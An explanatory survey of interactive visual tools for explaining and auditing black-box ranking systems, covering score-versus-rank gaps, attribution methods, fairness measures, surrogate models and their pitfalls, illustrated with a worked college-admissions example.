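# Explaining and Stress-Testing Black-Box Rankers with Interactive Visual Tools

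## What a ranker does and what an analyst can see of it

A ranker is a program that orders a set of items, such as job applicants, borrowers, universities, products or web pages. A high rank often brings an interview, a loan or a click, while a lower one often brings nothing. The people affected therefore have good reason to ask how the program reached its order, but many cannot find out. Engineers call a program a black box when outsiders can see its inputs and outputs but not the calculation between them, either because the owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex to follow.

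Researchers in data visualisation, databases and machine learning have built interactive tools for examining such rankers. Some explain a ranking by showing which properties of an item account for its place. Others stress-test it by letting the user change a mark, a weight or the set of competitors and see how much the order changes. Even small changes in rank can matter. *Auditing the Sensitivity of Graph-based Ranking with Visual Analytics* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Singh and Joachims in which a fall of as few as three places could cut a résumé's exposure to employers by more than 30 percent.

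### From attributes to a place in the order

A ranker usually starts with a table in which each row is an item (a candidate, when the item is a person) and each column is an attribute, such as a test score. *How Reliable are University Rankings?* (2020) describes how league tables are made. Every university has the same attributes, and each attribute has a weight. A function combines the attributes and weights into a score for each university, and sorting the scores from high to low gives the ranks, with 1 for the best. Often only the first k places count, which computer scientists call the top-k.

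*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a college that will interview four of its eight applicants. The college scores each applicant by adding 0.4 times their grade point average (GPA), 0.4 times their mark in the SAT admissions test and 0.2 times their essay mark.

| Candidate | GPA | SAT | Essay | Score | Rank | Rank by essay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 1 | 1 |
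| Cal | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Dia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Eli | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Fay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Kat | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 6 | 8 |
| Leo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 7 | 6 |
| Osi | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 8 | 7 |

The table loses information from left to right. Dia trails Cal by 0.2 points and Osi trails Leo by 0.8, but each gap becomes a difference of one place in rank. Eli and Fay have the same score, but only Eli gets an interview, so some rule has to break the tie. The table ranks the earlier row first, a convention that *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld, 2026) adopts because a ranking with ties is not well defined without a tie-breaking rule. Unlike Fay's score, which depends only on Fay's marks, Fay's rank also depends on the other seven candidates.

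Large commercial rankers add stages before and after the scoring. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the social network X assembles a timeline, using the code that the company published in 2025. The program gathers some 1,700 posts, drops those older than 48 hours or already seen by the viewer, and scores the rest, so a post can be missing from the timeline without ever being scored. The program then lowers some scores. Under the default settings, for example, it multiplies the score of a reply from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.5625. After another round of filters, it mixes in advertisements.

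### Score-based, learned and link-based rankers

The college's ranker is score-based, meaning that it sorts by a formula someone wrote, usually a weighted sum. For a learned ranker, engineers supply example rankings or records of what people preferred, and a training program fits a scoring rule that reproduces them as closely as it can. The ranker typically still computes a number for each item and sorts by it, but the rule behind the number may have no short written form. The X code of 2025 uses a model that predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each post, such as a like, a reply or a repost, and scores the post by a weighted sum of those predictions. X's release of January 2026 relies more on learning. According to PPC Land (2026), it uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and ranks by predicted engagement instead of features that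 engineers designed by hand.

Link-based rankers score items using the connections between them. The best known is PageRank, which Google started with. It first gives every web page the same score. Each page then divides its score among the pages it links to, and a page's new score is typically 85 percent of what it receives plus a small amount that is the same for every page. The calculation repeats until the scores settle, so a page ranks well when high-scoring pages link to it. Kleinberg's HITS method gives each page two scores. The authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and the hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to.

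With either method, an item can change rank even if nothing about it has changed. In a HITS ranking of political blogs, Xie and colleagues deleted one liberal blog, liberaloasis.com, and the liberal share of the top hundred fell from 82 to 77 percent.

Google's present search engine combines all of these approaches, so "score-based" and "learned" describe parts of it better than the whole. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), ruling on remedies in the government's monopoly case, described how raw signals, such as the number of clicks on a page, are combined into aggregate signals, then into top-level signals, and finally into one score per page. More than 100 raw signals enter the calculation, according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit in the case. PageRank is still an input to the measure of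 page quality, and Google lists it among its core systems in a public guide that also covers learned systems such as RankBrain and BERT.

### Three levels of access

An analyst with the most access has both the formula and the data, as in the college example, and can recompute every score. More often, the formula is secret but the analyst can query the ranker. The analyst can then submit real or invented items and record the order the ranker returns. For example, to find out where Fay would stand with a better essay, the analyst can submit that change and check her new position. An analyst with the least access has only the lists the owner publishes, perhaps with some of the attributes, and can't run any tests on the ranker.

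Yuan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) built *TRIVEA*, a visual tool for analysts in that last position. They train a surrogate, a model that imitates the hidden ranker, on published rankings and public data, and let the user examine the surrogate. They note that it imitates the combined effect of scoring and sorting and cannot learn the scoring formula itself, because outsiders never see the scores.

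Research on auditing AI systems in general defines access a little differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. It compares this with white-box access to the system's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and deployment details, and concludes that these two allow substantially more scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that black-box access is the weakest form of access to a trained model, and argues that auditors should have at least that much because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

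*Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings* (Yuan, Stoyanovich and Dasgupta, 2022) points out that publishers of university league tables typically describe their factors (for US News, 22 percent for graduation and retention and 20 percent for faculty resources) without giving the mathematical formula, and that neither universities nor students can validate or change the method.

Real cases also fall between the levels. X's 2025 code is public and shows the weighted sum, but all 30 ranking weights default to 0.0 and the company sets the real values elsewhere. An analyst can see which kinds of engagement the ranker adds up but not whether a reply counts for more than a like. (According to a document that accompanied the 2023 release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, or 150 times as much if the post's author engaged with the reply.) Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places like this, where running code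 depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release lacks.

Conversely, they found that the release still contains code from 2023 that the 2025 timeline no longer uses, with 36 references to parameters that the current code does not define. Anyone who read the release without checking which parts run would report on mechanisms that X has abandoned. Their four classes of inspectability usefully refine "open" and "closed": both the logic and the numbers are visible, only the logic is visible, only the call to an outside service is visible, or only a name is visible.

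### Who asks for an explanation

Different people have different questions about the same ranking. A decision-maker, such as a hiring manager or a student choosing a university, wants to know whether to trust it. A person who is ranked low wants to know why and how to rank higher. Designers need to know which part of the ranker to change, and an outside auditor needs to know whether it treats people correctly and legally.

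These people differ in what they want to know and in how much power they have. Yuan and colleagues observe that a university can make educated guesses about which of its data affect its position, whereas a job candidate, one of a great many, cannot see the ranker at all. One person can also hold two roles, as when a hiring manager writes the formula and then acts on its output. That manager may check only the top candidates, which creates false confidence in the order lower down.

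Designers have the best access to a ranker but still ask for explanations. In the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim explains that Google's engineers craft the vast majority of signals by hand so that they know what to fix when something breaks. In the earlier call, Nayak demonstrated an internal debugging tool that compares any two search results side by side, signal by signal. Much of the need for explanations comes from the number of people involved. *Orbit* (2024) draws on five months inside a team of 50, including scientists, software engineers and product managers, that maintains commercial product rankers and releases new models every month.

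People in different roles may also want explanations in different forms. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), candidates and recruiters preferred short, plain texts about why a job suited the candidate, while company representatives preferred graphs. Recruiters found the charts too mathematical and could reuse some of the texts almost word for word when persuading a company or a candidate. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) reports the same division from interviews with six people and adds that the company representatives also leaned towards text until they learned to read the graphs. Six interviews cannot establish what recruiters in general prefer, but they do give a reason not to design one display for everybody.

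### Why a known formula does not explain a ranking

Making the formula public does not answer all these questions. Judging by the college's short formula, the essay seems to matter half as much as the GPA or the SAT. Yet if the college ranked by the essay alone, the same four candidates would get interviews, in the same order.

The cause is in the data. Six of the eight candidates have a 4 in either GPA or SAT and a 5 in the other, for a total of 9. Because the two marks have equal weights, together they give each of these six candidates 3.6 points, and only the essay separates them. Leo and Osi, whose GPA and SAT marks add up to 8 and 6, drop to the bottom.

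Pliatsika and colleagues conclude that the essay is the most important attribute in the formula despite having the lowest weight. The table supports a somewhat narrower claim, that the essay decides the order near the top. Ranking by the essay alone leaves Eli, Fay, Leo and Osi tied for fourth place, and Eli gets the interview only because his row comes first. Ranking by the SAT alone, with the same rule for ties, selects the same four people for interview as the essay does, though in a different order. Across all eight candidates, the score correlates most closely with the SAT (0.85, against 0.61 for the essay and 0.54 for the GPA), in good part because Osi is so far behind. The GPA has the same weight as the SAT, but ranking by it alone would send Dia, Fay, Kat and Bob to interview. Equal weights do not mean equal influence here, and which attribute is most important depends on the outcome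 at issue.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows that this does not depend on the table being small, using the example of a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated but publications vary much more (a variance of 7 against 1 and 1), publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the index. If the dean then rescales all three to the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the index is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as research, even though the formula gives them equal weight.

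The paper then examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated weights hardly ever matched the variables' actual influence. In most cases, because of correlations in the data, no set of non-negative weights could have given the variables the importance the developers had announced.

The second gap is between score and rank, because a higher score doesn't always bring a higher rank. If Dia's essay mark rises from 4 to 5, the score goes from 4.4 to 4.6, but Dia stays third, tied with Bob and Cal but listed in a later row. A different rule for ties would have moved Dia up, but Osi's case doesn't depend on that rule. Two extra essay marks lift Osi's score from 3.0 to 3.4, and Osi is still last because Leo has 3.8. Fay needs only one extra essay mark to overtake Eli and get the interview. The formula treats Fay and Osi the same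 way, but Fay's score is closer to that of the next candidate up.

### Attribution, LIME and the Shapley value

An attribution is a set of numbers that divides an outcome among an item's attributes. For example, it shows how much of Dia's position is due to the GPA and how much to the essay. The outcome may be the score, the rank or a place in the top-k, and the numbers can differ depending on which is used. Standke and colleagues call this a value-based explanation because it starts from the item's own values. They distinguish it from a function-based explanation, which measures how much the ranker's settings, such as its weights, contributed to the result.

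LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues devised to explain classifiers, makes many slightly altered copies of one item, runs them through the ranker (or a surrogate) and fits a linear formula to the results. The coefficients indicate how strongly each attribute affects the result for this item and ones close to it, and they may be quite different for an item elsewhere in the list. Yuan and colleagues apply LIME to scores rather than ranks, because an item in first place can only stay there or fall, however its attributes change, and such lopsided results are a poor basis for the fit.

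The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain fairly among players who contributed unequally. Here the attributes are the players. The method reveals a candidate's marks one at a time, with typical values from the other candidates standing in for the marks still hidden, and records how much the outcome changes at each step. The size of each change depends on which marks are already known, so the method averages over every possible order. The shares add up exactly to the difference between this candidate's outcome and the average one, and no other division satisfies the same short list of fairness conditions. SHAP, the widely used software built on this idea, explains an item's score, as LIME usually does. Explaining the score is of limited help to someone in Osi's position, who can gain points and still be ranked last.

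## Choosing the views and controls

A candidate can gain points without gaining a place, so an analyst has to settle on a question before choosing a display. Al Hazwani, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *A Design Space for Explainable Ranking and Ranking Models*, offer a checklist of eight dimensions for that choice, including how many items and attributes the display must cover, whether it shows single values or whole distributions, and whether it explains one item's place or the ranker as a whole. They apply the checklist to different groups of users and expect data analysts, unlike end users, to compare many items at once. The checklist covers what to draw but not what the user can change, which they leave to future work even though most of the tools below depend on it.

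### Stacked bars and joining lines

Stacked bars show why one item ranks above another. *LineUp* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2013) presents a design that later tools still build on. It is a table with one row per item and the best item at the top. The program converts each attribute to a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by its weight and draws the results end to end as coloured segments. Each segment's length is one attribute's contribution, and the whole bar's length is the item's score.

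The width of a column sets the attribute's weight. To give the GPA more weight, the analyst drags its column wider. The rows reorder at once, with items that rise marked in green and those that fall in red. In the college's table, moving a hundredth of the total weight from the SAT to the GPA (SAT 0.39 and GPA 0.41, instead of 0.4 each) is enough to put Fay above Eli and into the last interview place.

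These colours soon fade, so for a lasting comparison the analyst takes a snapshot. This is a working copy of the ranking, shown beside the original, with lines joining each item's two positions. Gratzl and colleagues give the example of a student who starts from the QS World University Ranking, in which academic reputation carries 40 percent of the weight. The student removes citations and employer reputation from the copy, adds a score for arts and humanities, and follows the lines to see which universities move. The student also wants a university with a high official rank, so they add the official score to the new formula.

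Only the first segment in each row starts from a common line, so readers can compare that attribute across items much more accurately than the others. LineUp lets the analyst align the rows on a different attribute, but this makes the totals harder to compare.

The conversion to a common scale can do more damage, because it is hard to detect in the finished chart. By default, LineUp sets the ends of each scale to the lowest and highest values in the data. The college's GPAs run from 3 to 5 and its essay marks from 2 to 5, so one GPA mark covers half of its scale and one essay mark covers a third. Under the college's formula, two extra essay marks make up for one lost GPA mark. After the conversion it takes three, although the columns still show weights of 40 and 20 percent. LineUp hatches bars that come from a non-linear conversion, but this conversion is linear, so its bars are not hatched.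 The analyst can avoid the problem by setting the ends of the scales by hand.

The lines joining the two lists make large changes in rank look smaller than they are. If the gap between the lists equals the height of ten rows, a change of ten places gives a line at 45 degrees, twenty places 63 degrees and forty places only 76. Yuan and colleagues tried such lines in early versions of TRIVEA, found them cluttered when two rankings differed a lot, and replaced them with a plot of the size of each difference. Gratzl and colleagues also found many steep lines hard to read, and suggest sorting the list by change in rank.

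Trying weights by hand also shows an analyst only a few of the possible orders. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) reports that in CSMetrics, a ranking of computer science departments, moving a single weight from 0 to 1 produces 336 different orders of the top hundred.

Newer tools keep the table and extend it. LineUp.js, the current version for web browsers, works inside common data tools such as Jupyter and Power BI and can collapse a group of items into one row. *EventColumn* (2026) builds on Taggle, an extension of LineUp, and adds a column for sequences of events. *CritLens* (2026) helps people work out from reviews which criteria to use, whereas most visual tools let them sort and filter by attributes that someone has already chosen.

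### Score plotted against rank

To judge how secure a rank is, the analyst needs to see the gaps between scores. In *A Human-in-the-loop Workflow for Multi-Factorial Sensitivity Analysis of Algorithmic Rankers*, Yuan and Dasgupta (2023) draw each item as a dot, with rank on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical. Neighbouring items on a steep part of the curve have well-separated scores, so a small change is unlikely to swap them, while items on a flat part are nearly tied and their order may mean very little. The college's curve falls by 0.8 points over the six places from Bob to Leo and by another 0.8 in the single step from Leo to Osi, so Osi's last place is much more secure than Eli's fourth.

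Yuan and Dasgupta's tool works on simulated candidates. The analyst sets the averages and correlations of two attributes for each of two groups, chooses the weights, and watches the curve change. The dots are coloured by group, so the analyst can also see whether one group fills the top or is concentrated in a flat stretch of the curve.

In *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) summarise the curve by the slope of a straight line, fitted once to the top ten scores and once to the whole list. In their example, they call the ranking unstable if the line falls by 0.25 or less per place. A line through the college's eight scores falls by about 0.20 per place, so the ranking counts as unstable. If the college marked out of 100 instead of 5, the line would fall by 3.9 and the ranking would count as stable, even though the order of candidates would be unchanged.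 A cut-off like this therefore makes sense only for scores on a known scale. One outlier can also change the slope considerably. Without Osi, the line through the original scores falls by only 0.14 per place.

Even on a fixed scale, steepness has to be judged against how much the scores could plausibly change. A gap of 0.2 points is enough to rank one essay above another if the scores are exact, but it is weak evidence if two readers of the same essay often differ by a point.

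*ProbeScout* (2026) applies the distinction between score and rank to image search. It shows ranks and scores on separate vertical axes, with a line for each image running across them. The analyst can select a range on several axes at once. In a search for Hyundai hatchbacks, selecting strong evidence for "Hyundai" and weak evidence for "hatchback" picks out near misses such as Hyundai saloons. The analyst can also break an overall score down into its measurements to see whether they agree, which a single curve of total scores cannot show.

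### Waterfall charts and box plots

A waterfall chart breaks down the result for one item. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that the first bar starts at the average result, each later bar starts where the previous one ended, and the last bar ends at the item's own result. For Dia's score, the chart would start at the candidates' average of 4.1, rise by 0.3 for the GPA, fall by 0.1 for the SAT and rise by 0.1 for the essay, ending at 4.4. With a weighted sum, each bar is the weight times the distance from the average mark. The force plot, one of six displays that *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compares, puts the same numbers on a single line.

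Dia's SAT bar is negative because Dia's 4 is slightly below the average of 4.25, but a reader could easily misread it as meaning that a higher SAT mark would hurt. Half the candidates have a 4, which the chart doesn't show. *AcME* (2021) criticises waterfall and force plots because neither shows how an attribute's values are distributed.

The analyst also has to choose which result to break down, such as the score or the rank. To explain Texas A&M's place among 189 computer science departments, Pliatsika and colleagues drew one chart for each. Interdisciplinary research contributes most to the department's score, and theory lowers it. In the rank chart, systems research contributes most and theory helps slightly. Because a smaller rank number is better, they reverse the sign in the rank chart so a positive bar means a better place.

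An analyst can combine the breakdowns of many items to see which attributes matter in one part of the list. Pliatsika and colleagues divide the 189 departments into tenths by rank and plot each research area's contributions within each tenth. In the lower tenths, many departments have nearly the same score, so contributions to the score are small and hard to tell apart. Contributions to rank are more informative there, because a tiny difference in score can mean a difference of many places. These charts take some care to read. According to the paper's caption, AI research matters more than systems research below the top fifth, but according to its text, systems research matters most in every tenth.

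Yuan and Dasgupta use box plots, in which a box covers the middle half of a set of values. The analyst chooses a range of ranks, such as the top 40, and the program repeats the simulation (200 times in their example) and draws a box for each attribute, overall and by group. Each value is an average over the candidates in one simulation. A narrow box therefore means that the average hardly changes between simulations, though many readers would take it to mean that the attribute matters equally to every candidate.

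### Group shares and the nutritional label

An analyst can see which groups reach the top of a ranking by comparing each group's share of the top ranks with its share of all items. Yang and colleagues put two pie charts side by side, one for the top ten and one for all items. In their ranking of computer science departments, only large departments reach the top ten. The charts update when a weight changes, so the analyst can compare the shares before and after.

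Xie and colleagues apply the same comparison to link-based rankings. Their program removes each item in turn, measures how much the rest of the ranking changes, and lists the items by the size of that change. The analyst picks an item from the list, compares the rankings before and after its removal, and can add rules that narrow the list. The fall in the liberal share of political blogs came from this kind of test.

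Shares of a short list are coarse, since each item in a top ten accounts for ten percentage points. They also ignore order within the list. A pie chart of the top ten looks the same whether five women hold places 1 to 5 or places 6 to 10.

The pie charts are part of a larger summary that Yang and colleagues call Ranking Facts, after the nutritional labels on food. In *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, Stoyanovich and Howe trace the idea to 2016, when Stoyanovich and Goodman argued that whoever produces a ranking should be responsible for making it transparent. According to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a user uploads a table, writes a scoring formula and names a sensitive attribute such as gender, and the tool then produces the label.

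Its most useful feature is the contrast between two panels. "Recipe" lists the attributes in the formula with their weights, and "Ingredients" lists the attributes most closely associated with a high rank, whether or not the formula uses them. In the departments example, the formula includes the average score in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. But GRE scores don't correlate with the resulting ranks because, as the detailed panel shows, their range and median are much the same in the top ten as in the whole list. An attribute that doesn't affect the ranking may still appear under "Ingredients" because it tends to accompany something in the formula.

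The fairness panel runs three statistical tests, each of which labels the ranking fair or unfair. One compares a group's share at the top with its share overall, another measures how often its members rank above members of the other group, and a third, FA*IR, checks the group's representation at every point down the top-k. "Fair" means that the test did not find a difference large enough to rule out chance, so with few items even a strong bias can go undetected. The 2018 version also accepts only attributes with two values, so the example divides departments into "large" and "small".

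Yang and colleagues planned to have the tool suggest better formulas as well. *MithraRanking* (Guan, Asudeh and colleagues, 2019) does this. The user sets limits on acceptable weights, and the program searches within them for weights that give a more stable or fairer ranking.

### FairSight's workflow for group bias

A label can show that a group does badly without identifying where the problem starts. *FairSight* (Ahn and Lin, 2019) traces bias through the data, the model that ranks the data, and the resulting ranking. At each stage, the system is meant to help the analyst understand the process, measure any bias, identify its source and reduce it. One of its six linked views is for setting up the attributes and the model. The others show the ranking, the groups at each stage, one person beside similar people, the effect of each attribute, and all the rankings tried so far.

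The system has separate fairness measures for individuals and groups. For individuals, it finds the four people whose attributes are most similar to a given person's and checks how far apart their ranks are. For groups, it gives each qualified person in the top-k a credit of (n − r)/n, where r is the person's rank and n is the number of people. It then divides the protected group's total by the other group's total, so 1 means equal totals.

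In Ahn and Lin's worked example, a fictional credit analyst has to choose 45 of 250 loan applicants, half of them women, and wants to protect women from discrimination.

- The first model uses nine attributes, including sex, and the group ratio is 0.3, heavily in favour of men.
- The analyst removes sex, but the attribute table shows that marital status can stand in for it, since almost all the men are single and most of the women are married or divorced. With marital status gone too, the ratio is 0.53.
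- One view shows that the status of an applicant's bank account is linked to the cases in which similar people get very different ranks. Removing it brings the ratio to about 0.6.
- A learning method designed for fairness then brings it to 1.26.
- A chart of fairness at each possible cut-off shows that choosing 50 people instead of 45 improves fairness by a further 0.14 with no loss of accuracy, so the analyst chooses 50.

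The system also has a before-and-after display. It swaps one half of an attribute's values with the other half, retrains the model and draws the new order as a row of bars. Each bar's height shows a person's old rank, and its colour shows whether that person used to be in the top-k.

The example makes a good case for looking at the data first, because most of the investigation happens at that stage. Its ending is less convincing. A ratio of 1.26 is closer to equality than 0.3, but it still means that the women's total is 26 percent higher than the men's. Account status may also be a legitimate way to predict whether someone will repay, and Ahn and Lin accept that choosing attributes needs human judgement. Choosing the cut-off after seeing which one looks fairest will tend to make the result look fairer than it is.

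The group ratio can also make a fair ranking look unfair when one group is much larger, because it compares totals instead of averages. If one applicant in five were a woman and both groups were equally qualified, a ranking that ignored sex would score about 0.25. The example avoids this by sampling equal numbers of men and women, but real applicant pools will rarely be so balanced. Ahn and Lin warn of the same problem with their picture of a fair ranking. FairSight also handles only two groups at a time.

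In *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2025) object that FairSight and similar tools cannot show many models at once. FairSight does list its rankings for comparison, but a list of dozens is hard to use. Their display plots every model by its fairness and accuracy, and groups models that rely on similar attributes. They tried it on classifiers that predict income or responses to bank marketing, so it would need ranking measures before an analyst could use it on a ranker.

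### Filtering, pinning and comparing

TRIVEA lets the user restrict the charts to a range of ranks, such as 30 to 60, or to items with certain attributes, such as universities where more than 40 percent of students are women. Changing the range also changes the colours, which run from the top to the bottom of the chosen range. The university in 50th place therefore has the colour of a low rank in the range 1 to 50 and of a high rank in the range 50 to 100. The program also rescales the attributes' contributions to run from 0 to 1 within each range, so a contribution of 0.8 in one range may be larger or smaller than a contribution of 0.8 in another.

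Pinning an item keeps it highlighted while everything else changes. Yuan and colleagues imagine an official from New Jersey who pins the state in a ranking of state finances and steps through the years. New Jersey falls from 34th in 2006 to 46th in 2008, while its current assets shrink and its ratio of tax to income rises. The official concludes that these two changes hurt the state's rank. They may have, but a state can also fall because other states improve, and someone watching one highlighted dot can easily miss changes in the other 49.

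In the same example, comparing the two surrogate rankers that best fit the 2006 ranking shows that one puts current assets third in importance and the other eighth. An official who had looked at only one would have been too confident about the role of current assets.

### How much fits on a screen

LineUp shows about 100 items at a time at normal row height. A fish-eye mode, which enlarges the rows around a selected item and shrinks the rest, fits in many more but distorts the joining lines. LineUp also repeats colours after seven attributes. Taggle shrinks rows to a single pixel, which fits hundreds of items on the screen but leaves no room for their names. LineUp.js can handle more than a million rows, but a screen 1,000 pixels high can show at most one in a thousand of them at once.

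Displays that compare items with each other fill up faster. One of FairSight's views has a cell for every pair of people, so 250 applicants produce 31,125 different pairs. Ahn and Lin report clutter as numbers grow. For TRIVEA, Yuan and colleagues advise limiting the view to about five rankers or about 100 items when studying rankings and explanations together. For longer lists, an analyst has to filter or aggregate first, and can then miss what happens outside the selection.

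| Question | View | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Why is one item above another? | Stacked bars | Assuming that a mark is still worth what the original formula made it worth |
| Who moves if the weights change? | Two rankings with joining lines | Underestimating the largest moves, because steep lines look alike |
| How secure is a rank? | Score against rank | Treating places on a flat stretch as real differences |
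| What accounts for one item's result? | Waterfall chart | Taking a negative bar to mean that a higher value would hurt |
| Which attributes matter in one part of the list? | Box plots by rank band | Taking a narrow box of averages to mean that all candidates are alike |
| Which groups reach the top? | Shares before and after, or top-k against all | Reading a change of one item in a short list as a trend |
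| Is anything obviously wrong? | Nutritional label | Taking "fair" as proof that there is no bias |
| Where does group bias enter? | FairSight | Reading the group ratio without checking the sizes of the groups |

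## Rebuilding a hidden ranker from its published lists

Most of the displays above need either scores or a ranker that the analyst can rerun. An analyst who has only published lists has to rely on surrogate models, as in TRIVEA, measure how far each model misplaces each item, and look for explanations only where the fit is good.

### Training surrogates on past lists

Yuan and colleagues represent the data as a table X with a row for each item and a column for each attribute. The hidden ranker consists of a scoring formula f, which turns X into scores s, and a ranking formula r, which sorts the scores into the published ranking τ. The analyst has X and τ but not f or s, and trains a surrogate f̂ to produce a ranking τ̂ close to τ. The explanation for item i, written E(i, τ, X), depends on the whole table and ranking because an item's place depends on its competitors, as with Fay and Osi.

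Ordinary regression on the published ranks is a poor way to train a surrogate because it minimizes error in the predicted values, not mistakes in their order. *Synthesizing Scoring Functions for Rankings Using Symbolic Gradient Descent* (Chen, Manolios and Riedewald, 2024) gives an example with four items that should score 4, 3, 2 and 1. A model that predicts 8, 6, 2 and 0 ranks them correctly but has a squared error of 26, while one that predicts 3, 2, 4 and 1 puts the third item first and has a squared error of only 6.

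Yuan and colleagues therefore use learning-to-rank algorithms, which train on the order itself. These algorithms come from web search, where they learn from many lists, one for each query. Chen and colleagues argue that they don't suit a single published ranking, which amounts to a single training example. Yuan and colleagues address this by treating a publisher's yearly lists as repeated runs of one experiment. This works as long as the publisher keeps the same method. If the formula changes partway through, the surrogate learns a blend of the old and new formulas.

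Yuan and colleagues used two sets of lists. One is the Times Higher Education ranking for 2011 to 2016, which covers 818 universities and ten attributes, such as teaching, research and the percentage of female students. The other ranks the finances of the 50 US states from 2006 to 2016, using 33 attributes. The university table also includes total scores, so an analyst could fit a formula to them directly and see whether, for instance, the percentage of female students contributes to the score. Yuan and colleagues instead work from the ranks alone, as an analyst would have to with many published lists.

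### Measuring the fit

Precision@k is the share of the surrogate's first k items that belong in the true top k, in any order. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also accounts for order. In its usual form, each item has a grade g, which is highest for the item that should come first. The item at position i in the surrogate's list adds (2^g − 1) / log₂(i + 1) to a total. Dividing this total by the total for the correct order gives a score between 0 and 1.

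Suppose the college's top four have relevance grades from 4 for Bob down to 1 for Eli, and everyone else has 0. A surrogate that returns the right four in reverse order has a Precision@4 of 1 but an NDCG@4 of 0.60. A surrogate that ranks by GPA alone finds only two of the four, Dia and Bob, and has a Precision@4 of 0.50 and an NDCG@4 of 0.44.

Yuan and colleagues trained six surrogates on each dataset and report both measures for the top ten:

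| Algorithm | Universities, Precision@10 | Universities, NDCG@10 | States, Precision@10 | States, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate Ascent | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| LambdaMART | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| ListNet | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| MART | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| RankBoost | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Ranking SVM | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

On the university data, Precision@10 ranged from 0.07 to 0.98 and NDCG@10 from 0.19 to 0.65. LambdaMART and Ranking SVM found nearly all of the right ten universities but, judging by their NDCG, often put them in the wrong order. LambdaMART did badly on the states. Ten states drawn at random would have a Precision@10 of 0.20 on average, so Coordinate Ascent's 0.32 is not much better than chance.

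A poor fit is weak evidence about the hidden formula, because the algorithm may have missed a better fit. Coordinate Ascent and Ranking SVM both fit weighted sums, yet one reached a precision of 0.07 on the universities and the other 0.97. Yuan and colleagues found that linear regression and random forests sometimes beat the more sophisticated learning-to-rank algorithms, probably because those need more data than a few yearly lists provide.

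Both measures cover only the top ten, so they are little help to a university in 60th place. TRIVEA's deviation plot shows the fit item by item. Each row is a place in the published ranking, with one dot per surrogate. The further a dot is from the left edge, the more places that surrogate is off. A striped bar makes large errors stand out, and the user can hide everything beyond a chosen maximum deviation.

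The plot does not show whether the surrogate ranks an item too high or too low. Yuan and colleagues consider the direction less meaningful, but it can be useful. If every surrogate ranks a state several places too high year after year, the publisher may be penalizing the state for something that isn't in the table.

A good fit for a single item can also be luck. A random order of the 50 states puts about five of them within two places of their published rank. An analyst should therefore look for a good fit across several neighbouring items before relying on the explanation for any one of them.

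### Explaining the surrogate

TRIVEA applies LIME to the surrogate's scores, which are on whatever scale the training produced. A large LIME coefficient therefore means that the surrogate's score responds strongly to an attribute. It does not measure how many places a real university would gain by improving that attribute.

LIME also treats attributes as independent. When two attributes rise and fall together, it can give a negative coefficient to one that most people would expect to help. To make the charts readable for lay users, Yuan and colleagues rescaled each surrogate's contributions to run from 0 to 1. This keeps the contributions in order but loses the zero point. Contributions of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so an attribute with no effect looks moderately important and one that lowers the score looks unimportant.

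The charts have a strip for each attribute, with a dot marking each item's rescaled contribution. The strips are ordered from the highest average contribution to the lowest, and TRIVEA shows eight at a time. The dots shrink as the deviation grows, so that users pay most attention to the items that the surrogate places well. One of the four experts who gave feedback on the tool found this helpful for filtering out inaccurate ranks. But dot size measures only how well the surrogate places an item, so a university can have the largest possible dot even if the surrogate puts it in the right place for the wrong reasons.

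To check LIME, Yuan and colleagues added a second explainer based on individual conditional expectation (ICE), which varies one attribute of an item while keeping the others fixed and records how the surrogate's score changes. The two explainers' contributions correlated closely for most universities but often not for the states, and for many surrogates the correlations varied widely. With some surrogates, the explainers agreed more on items that the surrogate placed well, but this pattern was not consistent across surrogates or parts of the list.

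In one of the paper's examples, an imagined student uses the Ranking SVM surrogate to choose among universities ranked 51 to 100. ICE ranks the student–staff ratio as most important, which contradicts LIME. The student then compares Brown with Vanderbilt. Both explainers indicate that the student–staff ratio and the percentage of women matter more to Brown's rank, though their results for teaching differ. The student chooses Brown.

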